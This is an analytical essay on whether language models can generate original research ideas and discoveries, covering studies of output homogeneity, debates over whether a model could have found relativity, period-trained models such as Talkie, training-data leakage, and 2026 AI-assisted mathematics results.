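*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares newer models' ideas with people's by kind rather than quality. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, the researchers identified four to eight earlier papers that it had probably built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, also one of the nine, then sorted all the ideas by the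 research gap they addressed and the method they proposed.

Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Merging existing approaches was the main method in between 22.5% and 38.7% of the models' ideas and 5.1% of the human ideas. People more often explained something, measured it or examined how it could fail.

Part of this difference probably comes from the task. Someone asked to look for gaps across a handful of abstracts will naturally think of connecting them, whereas the human authors had spent months on their problem and had read much else. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while each model's idea was a first attempt. The models' individual ideas could still be specific. The model that sorted the ideas also rated how precisely each one identified the obstacle it addressed, and Claude Sonnet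 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers.

### Time is a river

A set of ideas can be narrow even if each idea is good. On the word test, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant", while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in only 1.4%. The test doesn't penalise this repetition because it scores each list separately, so a program that always printed the same excellent list would get an excellent score every time.

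Someone who asks a chatbot for a story sees only that story, and may well find it original. They would have to read what the chatbot wrote for a hundred other people to discover that many of the stories share a plot. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated stories that people wrote with AI assistance as more creative than stories written without it, but the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

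Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between the answers' embeddings. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

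Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this evidence and found it weaker than it looked. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and those have a similarity of only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when they express different ideas. A metaphor about a river and one about a thief, for example, can easily score 0.7. Among answers with different ideas, between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. A real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original reference point suggests.

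Schaeffer and colleagues also found no similarly large group of answers comparing time to weaving. Of the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% compared time to a river, only 3.3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied. A more important gap in the evidence is that nobody had asked people the same question. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot but gave up because they suspected that most of the people they had hired online were using language models.

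For other tasks, researchers do have human answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that a group of models gave much less varied answers than a group of people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured how much of the range of human answers models cover. It counted a human answer as covered if at least one of a model's answers had nearly the same meaning. Suppose four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing covers three of the four. As a benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured how much the same number of answers from other people covered.

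| Task | Models, low temperature | Models, higher temperature | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

The models mostly covered typical human answers and missed unusual ones. In the fan fiction, they were more likely to cover passages with familiar characters, places and dialogue, and less likely to cover passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter world. Fragmentary prose is not always good, so some of what the models missed may have little value. All five models were also small, with at most 32 billion weights, and leading models may do better.

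Comparing one model with a crowd is also somewhat unfair. Fifty answers from a model are like fifty answers from one author who forgets each answer before giving the next, so we would expect them to vary less than answers from fifty people with different lives. This explains repetition within a model, but not why different models resemble one another. Yang and colleagues pooled the answers of several models, and the pool still covered less than the other people did, although it contained more answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar training data, including text from other models, but could not check this.

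### Getting more variety out of a model

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this more than doubled coverage for the unusual uses and the unrelated words. For the unusual uses, it lowered the share of the models' answers that fell within the human range only from 97% to 92%. The share for other people was 90%, so the models were still slightly more conventional than people at the higher temperature.

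Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a different way of choosing tokens. It drops every token whose probability is too low relative to the most likely token's, which allows a higher temperature without producing gibberish. Most answers remained very similar, and they concluded that developers also need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this was a poor test of what users can do without retraining, because the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected show no gain in diversity.

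Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried five new wordings of the request when they asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics. In the most effective one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the best wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted by idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers were impossible to sort, so some of the added variety may be only in how the answers were phrased. The researchers did not check whether the metaphors were any good.

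*IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for practical problems. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions still resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

In their metaphors about time, the models compared it to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. The models could evidently produce the rarer comparisons but seldom chose one when they gave a single metaphor. Asking for twenty ideas and picking one may therefore give a user something less common than asking for the best idea, though the user then does part of the creative work.

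### People recombine too

Defenders of models often reply that people also combine what they have absorbed. Goedecke makes this point about ideas in general, and it also applies to art. Kant says that artists learn from earlier works, and he distinguishes those who copy a work from those it inspires to do something original. Gutenberg's printing press combined cast metal type with a screw press like those already used to make wine. If such an invention counts as creative, the fact that a model's output consists of familiar parts does not show that the model lacks creativity.

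The reply doesn't show that models combine things as well as people do. A beginner and a grandmaster both make only legal chess moves, but the grandmaster chooses better ones. Si and colleagues' follow-up suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weak at choosing. From a large number of its own proposals, it had picked the ones it judged best, yet they disappointed once researchers carried them out.

Only 12% of the human papers in Chen and colleagues' figures set out to connect separate lines of work, but this doesn't refute the reply. The figures describe how a finished paper presents its idea, not how the authors came to it. Someone who decides to measure a neglected effect may have borrowed the question from one field and the instrument from another. The figures are better evidence that models combine ideas in a more obvious way, by joining the papers in front of them.

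People also have different knowledge to combine. A farmer, a nurse and a violin maker each know different things that nobody has written down. A language model is trained on far more text than any of them has read, but every copy is trained on the same text. This may be why a model can do better than the average person on a single list of words and still produce much less variety than a crowd. If so, giving different copies different experiences might increase the variety, but making the model larger would not necessarily do so.

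The hardest question for the reply is whether combining is enough for what Boden calls transformation. The word "combine", like "mix", can be used so broadly that it covers every idea people have had, even negative numbers, but then we learn nothing from the reply about what a model can do. If the word is used more narrowly, it is unclear whether the people who changed the rules of geometry were only combining. We would have to look at particular cases to find out, and critics mention Einstein's most often.

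## Could a model make a discovery like relativity?

Between 1905 and 1915, Albert Einstein changed what physicists mean by time, space and gravity, with very few new measurements to go on. His special theory of relativity (1905) rests on two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a constant velocity, and everyone measures the same speed of light. The general theory (1915) also covers accelerated motion and explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented the general theory. He thinks a current model could plausibly have done the derivations but could not have found the assumptions.

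### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy takes his terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. An astronomer can use Newton's law of gravitation and the present positions of the planets to calculate where Saturn will be next year. Induction goes from many cases to a rule. If a hundred objects all fall with the same acceleration, we conclude that every object does. Abduction guesses what would explain something surprising. In the 1840s Uranus was not quite where Newton's law predicted, so the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the place he had calculated.

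Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack abduction. He calls deduction analytic and induction synthetic, so his view does not support critics who say models can make only analytic judgements.

This is too strong as a claim about abduction in general. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects a loose heat shield is making an abduction, and language models are good at this sort of guess. In the ARC-AGI benchmark, a solver has to guess each puzzle's hidden rule from two to five examples. Zahavy himself says that these puzzles require an abductive leap, and OpenAI's o3 solved most of those in the first version in 2024. His argument is really about a rarer case, in which the explanation is a new law instead of a new planet or a loose part.

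### A theory with almost no errors

Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well, with one known exception. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explained all but 43 arcseconds of that turning per century. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy per orbit is about a tenth of an arcsecond, or one 12-millionth of a full turn.

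Zahavy argues that a program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found next to nothing to correct. If the penalty L is the squared error, the push on a weight w is

∂L/∂w = 2 · (prediction − observation) · ∂(prediction)/∂w

and it shrinks along with the error. The small error that remained did not point to relativity either. Le Verrier explained Mercury the way he had explained Uranus, by an unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan and never found. Adding a planet is a much smaller change than rebuilding the theory. Zahavy directs this argument at the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who holds that discovery is compression, a search for the shortest description of what we observe. General relativity looks compact today, but for years Einstein's work made the equations more complicated, and Zahavy thinks a program bent on compression would have settled for Vulcan.

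But a theory can fit the data and still leave a coincidence unexplained. In Newton's theory an object has two masses. Its inertial mass mᵢ resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, so it falls with the acceleration

a = (m_g / mᵢ) · g

Lead and wood fall equally fast only if this ratio is the same for both, and Newton's theory does not require that. Newton checked it to one part in a thousand, and by Zahavy's figures the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion. Suppose a theory allows any ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. The chance that a given material comes within a billionth of 1 is then one in a hundred million, so a theory that requires the ratio to be 1 saves about 27 bits for every material tested. Physicists got the same saving by adding "the two masses are always equal" as a bare fact, so compression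 alone would not have led to relativity. It would, however, have drawn attention to the equality of the two masses, which Einstein set out to explain.

So the data lacked errors. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on Vafa and colleagues' study of orbits, proposes judging AI systems by their accuracy and also by how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) reports this in a summary of an article by Philip Ball in *Nature*.

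### The man falling from a roof

In 1907 Einstein realised that somebody falling freely from a roof feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. Acceleration can also produce the effect of gravity where there is none. If a passenger in a closed lift accelerating upwards through deep space lets go of a key and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, and to the passenger they seem to fall. Einstein proposed that the passenger is right, and that acceleration and gravity are the same thing over a small region. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

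Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have deduced this, since it is a premise, or inferred it from data, since no data required it. He thinks Einstein imagined being in the lift and recognised the sensation. A language model has only words about falling, so Zahavy thinks it lacks this source of new axioms. He doesn't think programs that generate video solve the problem, since they show an apple falling only because unsupported things usually fall in their training data. He is more hopeful about systems such as DeepMind's Genie, which generate a simulated world that an agent can act in. To repeat Einstein's experiment, an agent would need to be able to cut the lift's cable and see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and allows that something else could replace sensation in mathematics.

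Part of the lift argument needs no sensation, however. If every material falls with the same acceleration, nobody can tell a resting lift on earth from an accelerating one in space by dropping things. Einstein boldly assumed that nobody could tell them apart by any other experiment either, including experiments with light. While a beam of light crosses the accelerating lift, the lift moves up a little, so the beam hits the far wall slightly lower. Gravity must therefore bend light too.

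It's hard to see how remembered sensations could have supplied this step. Light crosses a lift three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. In that time it drops by

½ · 9.8 · (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

which is less than the width of a proton. Nobody has ever felt or seen this, and a simulator trained on ordinary video would not contain it. Simulation might suggest the image of the lift, but the general principle goes far beyond anything in the image, and a model could state it in words and work out its consequences. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. That is testimony about how one person did it, and others may get there by a different route.

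### Conflicts between theories

Zahavy concedes that an AI could search the scientific literature for contradictions, much as programs search code for bugs. It could find that Maxwell's equations, which give light a fixed speed, conflict with Newton's idea that time is the same for everyone. A similar conflict led to general relativity. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but in special relativity nothing can travel faster than light. Anyone could have found this conflict in published work by the end of 1905, without making an observation. Zahavy even counts it as deduction to propose a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's theory. He objects only that finding a contradiction is different from resolving it.

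The history supports his point. Einstein was not the only physicist who tried to reconcile gravity with special relativity. In 1912 and 1913 Gunnar Nordström, a Finn, published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and was much simpler than Einstein's. It got Mercury's orbit wrong, and it implied that gravity does not bend light, which the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted. A search for consistency and unity can therefore produce serious candidates when data are scarce, but it may produce several, and choosing between them then requires observations or good judgement.

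Much of Einstein's own work was also a search with checks. By Zahavy's account, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations by 1913 but rejected them because they mistakenly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. This delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could find and remove such an error by systematically trying different sets of assumptions. His claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the jump therefore applies only to a handful of principles, and he supports it with an argument about sensation but no experiment.

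### Beliefs ahead of the data

Einstein was committed to the unity of physics long before anyone could test his theory. Ian Leslie's newsletter, The Ruffian, compares such convictions to search heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding where to look. It also cites Michael Faraday, whose Christian faith in an orderly creation led him to expect that apparently separate forces were connected.

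Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that people can believe something that existing data do not support, or even contradict, and then create the data that would support it. Their main example is powered flight. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash in 1896, and around 1900 respected scientists thought that a machine heavy enough to carry a person would never fly. Felin and Holweg argue that a model trained on the texts of the time would have repeated this view. The Wright brothers instead divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. They tested some 200 wing shapes in their wind tunnel and concluded that a figure engineers had long used to calculate lift was about 50% too high.

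A model trained on text from 1900 might well predict that people will never fly, but the Wrights did not make progress by predicting whether people would fly. A user can tell a model to assume that flight is possible and to list what would have to be true, and an agent with access to a wind tunnel could run the tests. Felin and Holweg have a good objection to relying on a model's predictions, but their objection is weaker against what a model could do if given a goal and equipment. Conviction ahead of the data also has a poor record on average, though we tend to remember the cases that worked out. Le Verrier believed in the planet Vulcan, which does not exist, on the same grounds that had led him to Neptune, and inventors of perpetual motion machines have also been convinced that their machines would work.

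### Two proposals for a test

At the India AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of general AI. Developers would train a language model only on knowledge from before a cutoff in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it may seem. By then Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and, that same year, a calculation of how much the sun should bend starlight. If the training data included those papers, the model would already have the equivalence principle, the insight that Zahavy considers the hardest to get. It would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry, which Einstein did in 1912. To test whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle itself, the cutoff would have to be before 1907, or before 1905 for special relativity.

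*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller procedure. Developers first submit their system and its training method. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance which one, and assembles all the knowledge that came before it and nothing later. The system gets a description of the problems that scientists faced at the time. If it requests the result of an experiment that scientists of the period could have done, the experts supply it. Otherwise the system may design a feasible experiment of its own, and the experts arrange for someone to do it. The test ends when the system declares success or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

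This has the great advantage of letting the system ask for data, as a scientist would. But experts who know the answer find it hard not to give it away. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against a "guiding hand", yet their example of a starting problem for special relativity is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this by 1905. Einstein derived it from his theory, so asking a system to explain it gives away much of the solution.

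"Formally equivalent" is also a poor criterion for this particular discovery. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed in 1887 to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, he proposed that objects moving through it become shorter in just the way that hides the effect. By 1904 he had essentially the equations that Einstein derived a year later:

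t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, v is the speed of a second observer, and c is the speed of light. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical aid, whereas Einstein took it to be the time on the second observer's clock. A system that produced Lorentz's theory would have the right formulas without the new concept of time, so judges would have to read its explanation as well as its equations. They should also consider that nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed the test.

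### A physicist from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a version of the experiment. He trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He gave it observations that the physics in its training text could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, or quanta. Hla also described the thought experiment with the lift.

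According to Zhang, the model mostly failed, writing plausible physical language that imitated its sources without grasping how the phenomena were related. Its best suggestion was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which sounds close to quanta. But the model may have been applying an existing idea to a new case. In 1896 and 1897 the British physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a long succession of independent pulses in the ether, and his papers or reports of them may have been in the training data. The model's suggestion also doesn't link the energy of each pulse to the light's frequency, and that link is what made Einstein's proposal useful.

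Hla then trained the model on physics texts and, after that, used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about contradictions between observations and nineteenth-century physics. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on physics for an intermediate version, and a later version did better. Such scores are some evidence that a model can explain a problem somebody has pointed out, but little evidence that it could notice one. Rewarding a good explanation of the photoelectric effect also requires recognising one, which takes knowledge from after 1900, and with enough rounds of training some of this knowledge can pass into the weights.

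### Talkie, a model from 1930

Talkie was the largest model of this kind when it came out. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that it has 13 billion weights and that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published by the end of 1930 are in the public domain in the United States. Relativity is therefore no test for Talkie, because its training text could include newspaper reports about the theory from the 1920s. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues proposed future tests based on later work, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent and the patent for photocopying.

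The researchers have measured simpler things. They calculated how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also tested whether models trained on text from before computers could write Python programs, given a few examples in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small success, but it depended on treating decoding as the reverse of encoding, and no text from before 1931 could have shown Talkie how to write that in Python.

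To find out how much of a result is due to the age of the text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and work with numbers. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from errors that software makes when it reads scans of old print. A model learns only 30% as efficiently from this text as from text typed by people, or 70% after a simple automatic clean-up.

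### What a small model's failure tells us

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so it's easy to compare these models with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |

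Hla's model had about a seven-hundredth of GPT-3's training, and GPT-3 got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. Nobody would expect a system at that level to discover relativity, whether or not Zahavy is right about abduction, so the model's failure is hardly evidence for or against his view.

A modern twin, meaning a model of the same size that has read about relativity, could help here too. If the twin can't use relativity to solve simple problems, the period model's failure to discover it shows only that both models are bad at physics. A period model should also pass an ordinary physics exam from its own time before anyone asks it for a new theory.

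Larger period models will run into a shortage of text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Less text survives from before 1905. Reinforcement learning on problems from old textbooks might make up for some of the shortage, since it improves a model's reasoning without adding facts from later years.

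### How leaked knowledge can imitate discovery

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge may have leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues write that period models are free of contamination "by construction", but they also report leaks. They trained a program to recognise anachronistic phrases and removed the documents it flagged. Talkie still correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936, listed laws he had signed, and gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang adds that it sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s.

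Later knowledge gets into the training text when a library has recorded the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor has added an introduction or a footnote. If documents average 5,000 tokens, Talkie's collection contains about 52 million of them, and even a filter with an error rate of one in a million would leave about 50 documents with later knowledge in them. Modern software for reading scans is more accurate than older software, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Training for conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like those on today's websites.

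A subtler bias also comes from which old texts have survived. In a Hacker News discussion under a comment by eqmvii, the user gwern suggested that people may have preserved, printed and scanned some documents because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. Even without any later text, such a collection would point towards relativity more strongly than the literature of the time did.

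Researchers have tried to measure leaks, with limited success. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff indicates a leak, but one about an earlier event proves little, because the model may have learned it from a later account. Rising surprise after the cutoff, as with Talkie, is weak evidence of a clean collection. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese whose texts end in 1840, found a similar rise in models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text.

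In the test with dated events, a correct statement about something after the cutoff counts as a leak, but in Hassabis's experiment the same kind of statement would count as a discovery. To tell which it is, judges would have to look at how the model reached the statement. A leaked answer is likely to contain other details, such as the name "spacetime", modern notation or an expedition to photograph an eclipse. A real derivation should include false starts, and the model should be able to defend each step and work out consequences that its judges did not ask for. The developers could also search the training data for the key phrases, remove whatever they find and retrain the model.

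### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Since period models are weak, some researchers test modern ones and try to keep them from using later knowledge. Telling a model to pretend that it is 1904 doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that later knowledge still gets into the answers, especially when it is indirectly related to the question.

Another approach is to disguise the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, removes the technical terms from landmark discoveries and presents them as conceptual puzzles, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution instead of reciting it. It is hard to know whether the disguise has worked, and an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how it can fail. An open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the existing theory,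 as Einstein's did and Lorentz's did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Rival accounts | With names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no fit statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |

Once the names were removed, the model did no better than chance overall. Relativity was the exception, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognizable whatever letters are used. Relativity may therefore be the worst choice for a disguised test.

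*Null Controls* takes the drop in accuracy in the other cases as a sign that the model had recognised the episodes rather than understood them. The two invented cases don't fit this explanation well, because no history book describes them, yet the model's accuracy still fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. Meaningful names evidently help a model to reason, as they help people, so disguising a problem can make it harder for reasons unrelated to recall.

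A third approach, proposed by Robert Yang in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), is to remove a known result from a trained model, along with its paraphrases and anything that implies it too directly, and then test whether the model can derive it again from permitted axioms and tools. This would allow researchers to use the strongest models. It might be practical for a minor theorem. Relativity is a much harder case because it is part of what a model has learned about satellite navigation, particle accelerators and the energy of the sun, and removing all of that would mean removing most of modern physics.

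Deletion is also less thorough than it sounds. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported in 2024 that after applying current unlearning methods, they could restore 88% of a model's original accuracy on the removed facts by training it on other facts from the same set. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the model had stopped producing it. A model that appeared to derive a deleted theorem might likewise be recovering it from its weights.

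Wolf suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about, which would avoid the need for small models or deletion. Researchers would have to act fast and check that no preprint or conference talk had hinted at the result before the model's cutoff. They would also be limited to that year's discoveries, few of which will be on the scale of relativity. If they instead choose a problem that nobody has solved, they don't need to hide anything.

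## Have language models discovered anything that people did not know?

In February 2025 the answer seemed to be no. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He asked why, if models have memorised nearly everything people have written, they haven't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. The blogger had joked in 2023 that models had probably made discoveries but nobody had asked them. By 2025 the blogger was less sure, and Patel had heard no good answer.

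The record now looks very different, at least in mathematics. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous ones mathematicians solved each year. They solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. In 2026 they solved 13, all with AI, including three that the list did not yet show. It is harder to say how much of this the models contributed and how much they took from people.

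### Frozen weights and background thinking

The writer Gwern tried to answer Patel in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares it to a person who cannot form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. People also never stop thinking, whereas a model does nothing between prompts. While washing the dishes, someone may think of a pun, an old worry or, once in a lifetime, a brilliant idea.

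Gwern's remedy is a "day-dreaming loop". A program draws two concepts at random from a store and prompts a model to find a connection that isn't obvious. Given "bat" and "fog at sea", a model whose training data didn't mention sonar might come up with the idea. The program then prompts a model to act as a critic and score the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. It adds good ideas to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other concepts.

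Nearly every pair is useless. Ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs, and each idea the program saves adds another ten thousand. Gwern guesses that the search could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to use, which few people would pay for an occasional insight. The loop also needs a good critic. Gwern assumes that recognising a good idea is easier than having one, but in Si and colleagues' follow-up, the ideas a model had ranked highest proved disappointing when researchers carried them out.

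The proofs of 2026 suggest that fixed weights are less of an obstacle than Gwern thought, since the models' weights presumably stayed fixed while they worked. The clearer change was in the amount of thinking. Pagel describes systems that propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and make many attempts in parallel, while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. But these systems worked on problems that people had already posed. Gwern's loop is meant to find connections that nobody would think to ask about, so Patel's question is still partly open.

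### Ten problems with published solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open only to mean that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted the post.

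This is the clearest case of a model returning what people already knew. On the five levels of novelty, the solutions were known facts, so mathematics gained no new theorem. Finding them was still useful, because Bloom learned something he did not know. A solution can go unnoticed for decades if the paper never mentions Erdős and uses different terms, because a keyword search will miss it.

New solutions followed within months. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in the proof checker Lean, solved Erdős problem 728, which is about when some products of factorials divide others. The result was new, but Nat Sothanaphan, who turned the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics, described its strategy as similar to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance.

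Problem 281 is harder to classify. GPT-5.2 Pro proved it in the same month, and a visitor to Bloom's site then noticed that it also follows from two much older theorems. In a sense the answer was already in the literature, but apparently nobody had combined the two theorems. The result falls between a short inference and a new truth that takes long work.

### Answers that mathematicians did not expect

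In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a much more famous Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for n points, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Pagel writes that for 80 years mathematicians had expected him to be right.

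In July Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture with the help of AI, again contrary to general expectation. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. It states that if such a map meets a certain condition, which guarantees that we can undo it in a small region around any point, then we can undo it everywhere (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). In October OpenAI released an answer to a question that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, about whether a certain kind of help would let quantum computers carry out any operation quickly. The answer was yes, and Aaronson says most people in the field had expected the opposite.

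These cases count against the view that a model can only repeat the prevailing opinion in its training data. A model asked in 2025 whether Erdős was right about the points would probably have said yes, just as Felin and Holweg expected a model trained on texts from 1900 to rule out flight. But a model that searches for a proof or a counterexample can reach the opposite answer, because a counterexample is valid even if it contradicts the published consensus. All three results belong on the fourth level, which covers new truths that take long search or proof.

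### Where the ideas came from

In *Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes from Product Expansion*, Bafna, Li and Nguyen (2026) used GPT 6 to construct an error-correcting code for quantum computers that allows a quick test for errors. They chose the general framework, the geometric structure and an unproved conjecture to build on, and the model produced a construction that used a variant of the conjecture. They then spent "significant effort" understanding the draft and traced many of its ideas to earlier papers. When they prompted it further, the model also produced a proof of the conjecture, which they left out because they had not checked it. The construction is a nontrivial new combination of ideas, on the border between the third level and the fourth.

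The results on fluids are similar. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with significant input from AI, that several such equations do blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) traces their strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had proved blow-up only with a rougher force. The strategy is to add small, rapid ripples to a flow repeatedly, with the slower motion amplifying each set until those ripples dominate the flow.

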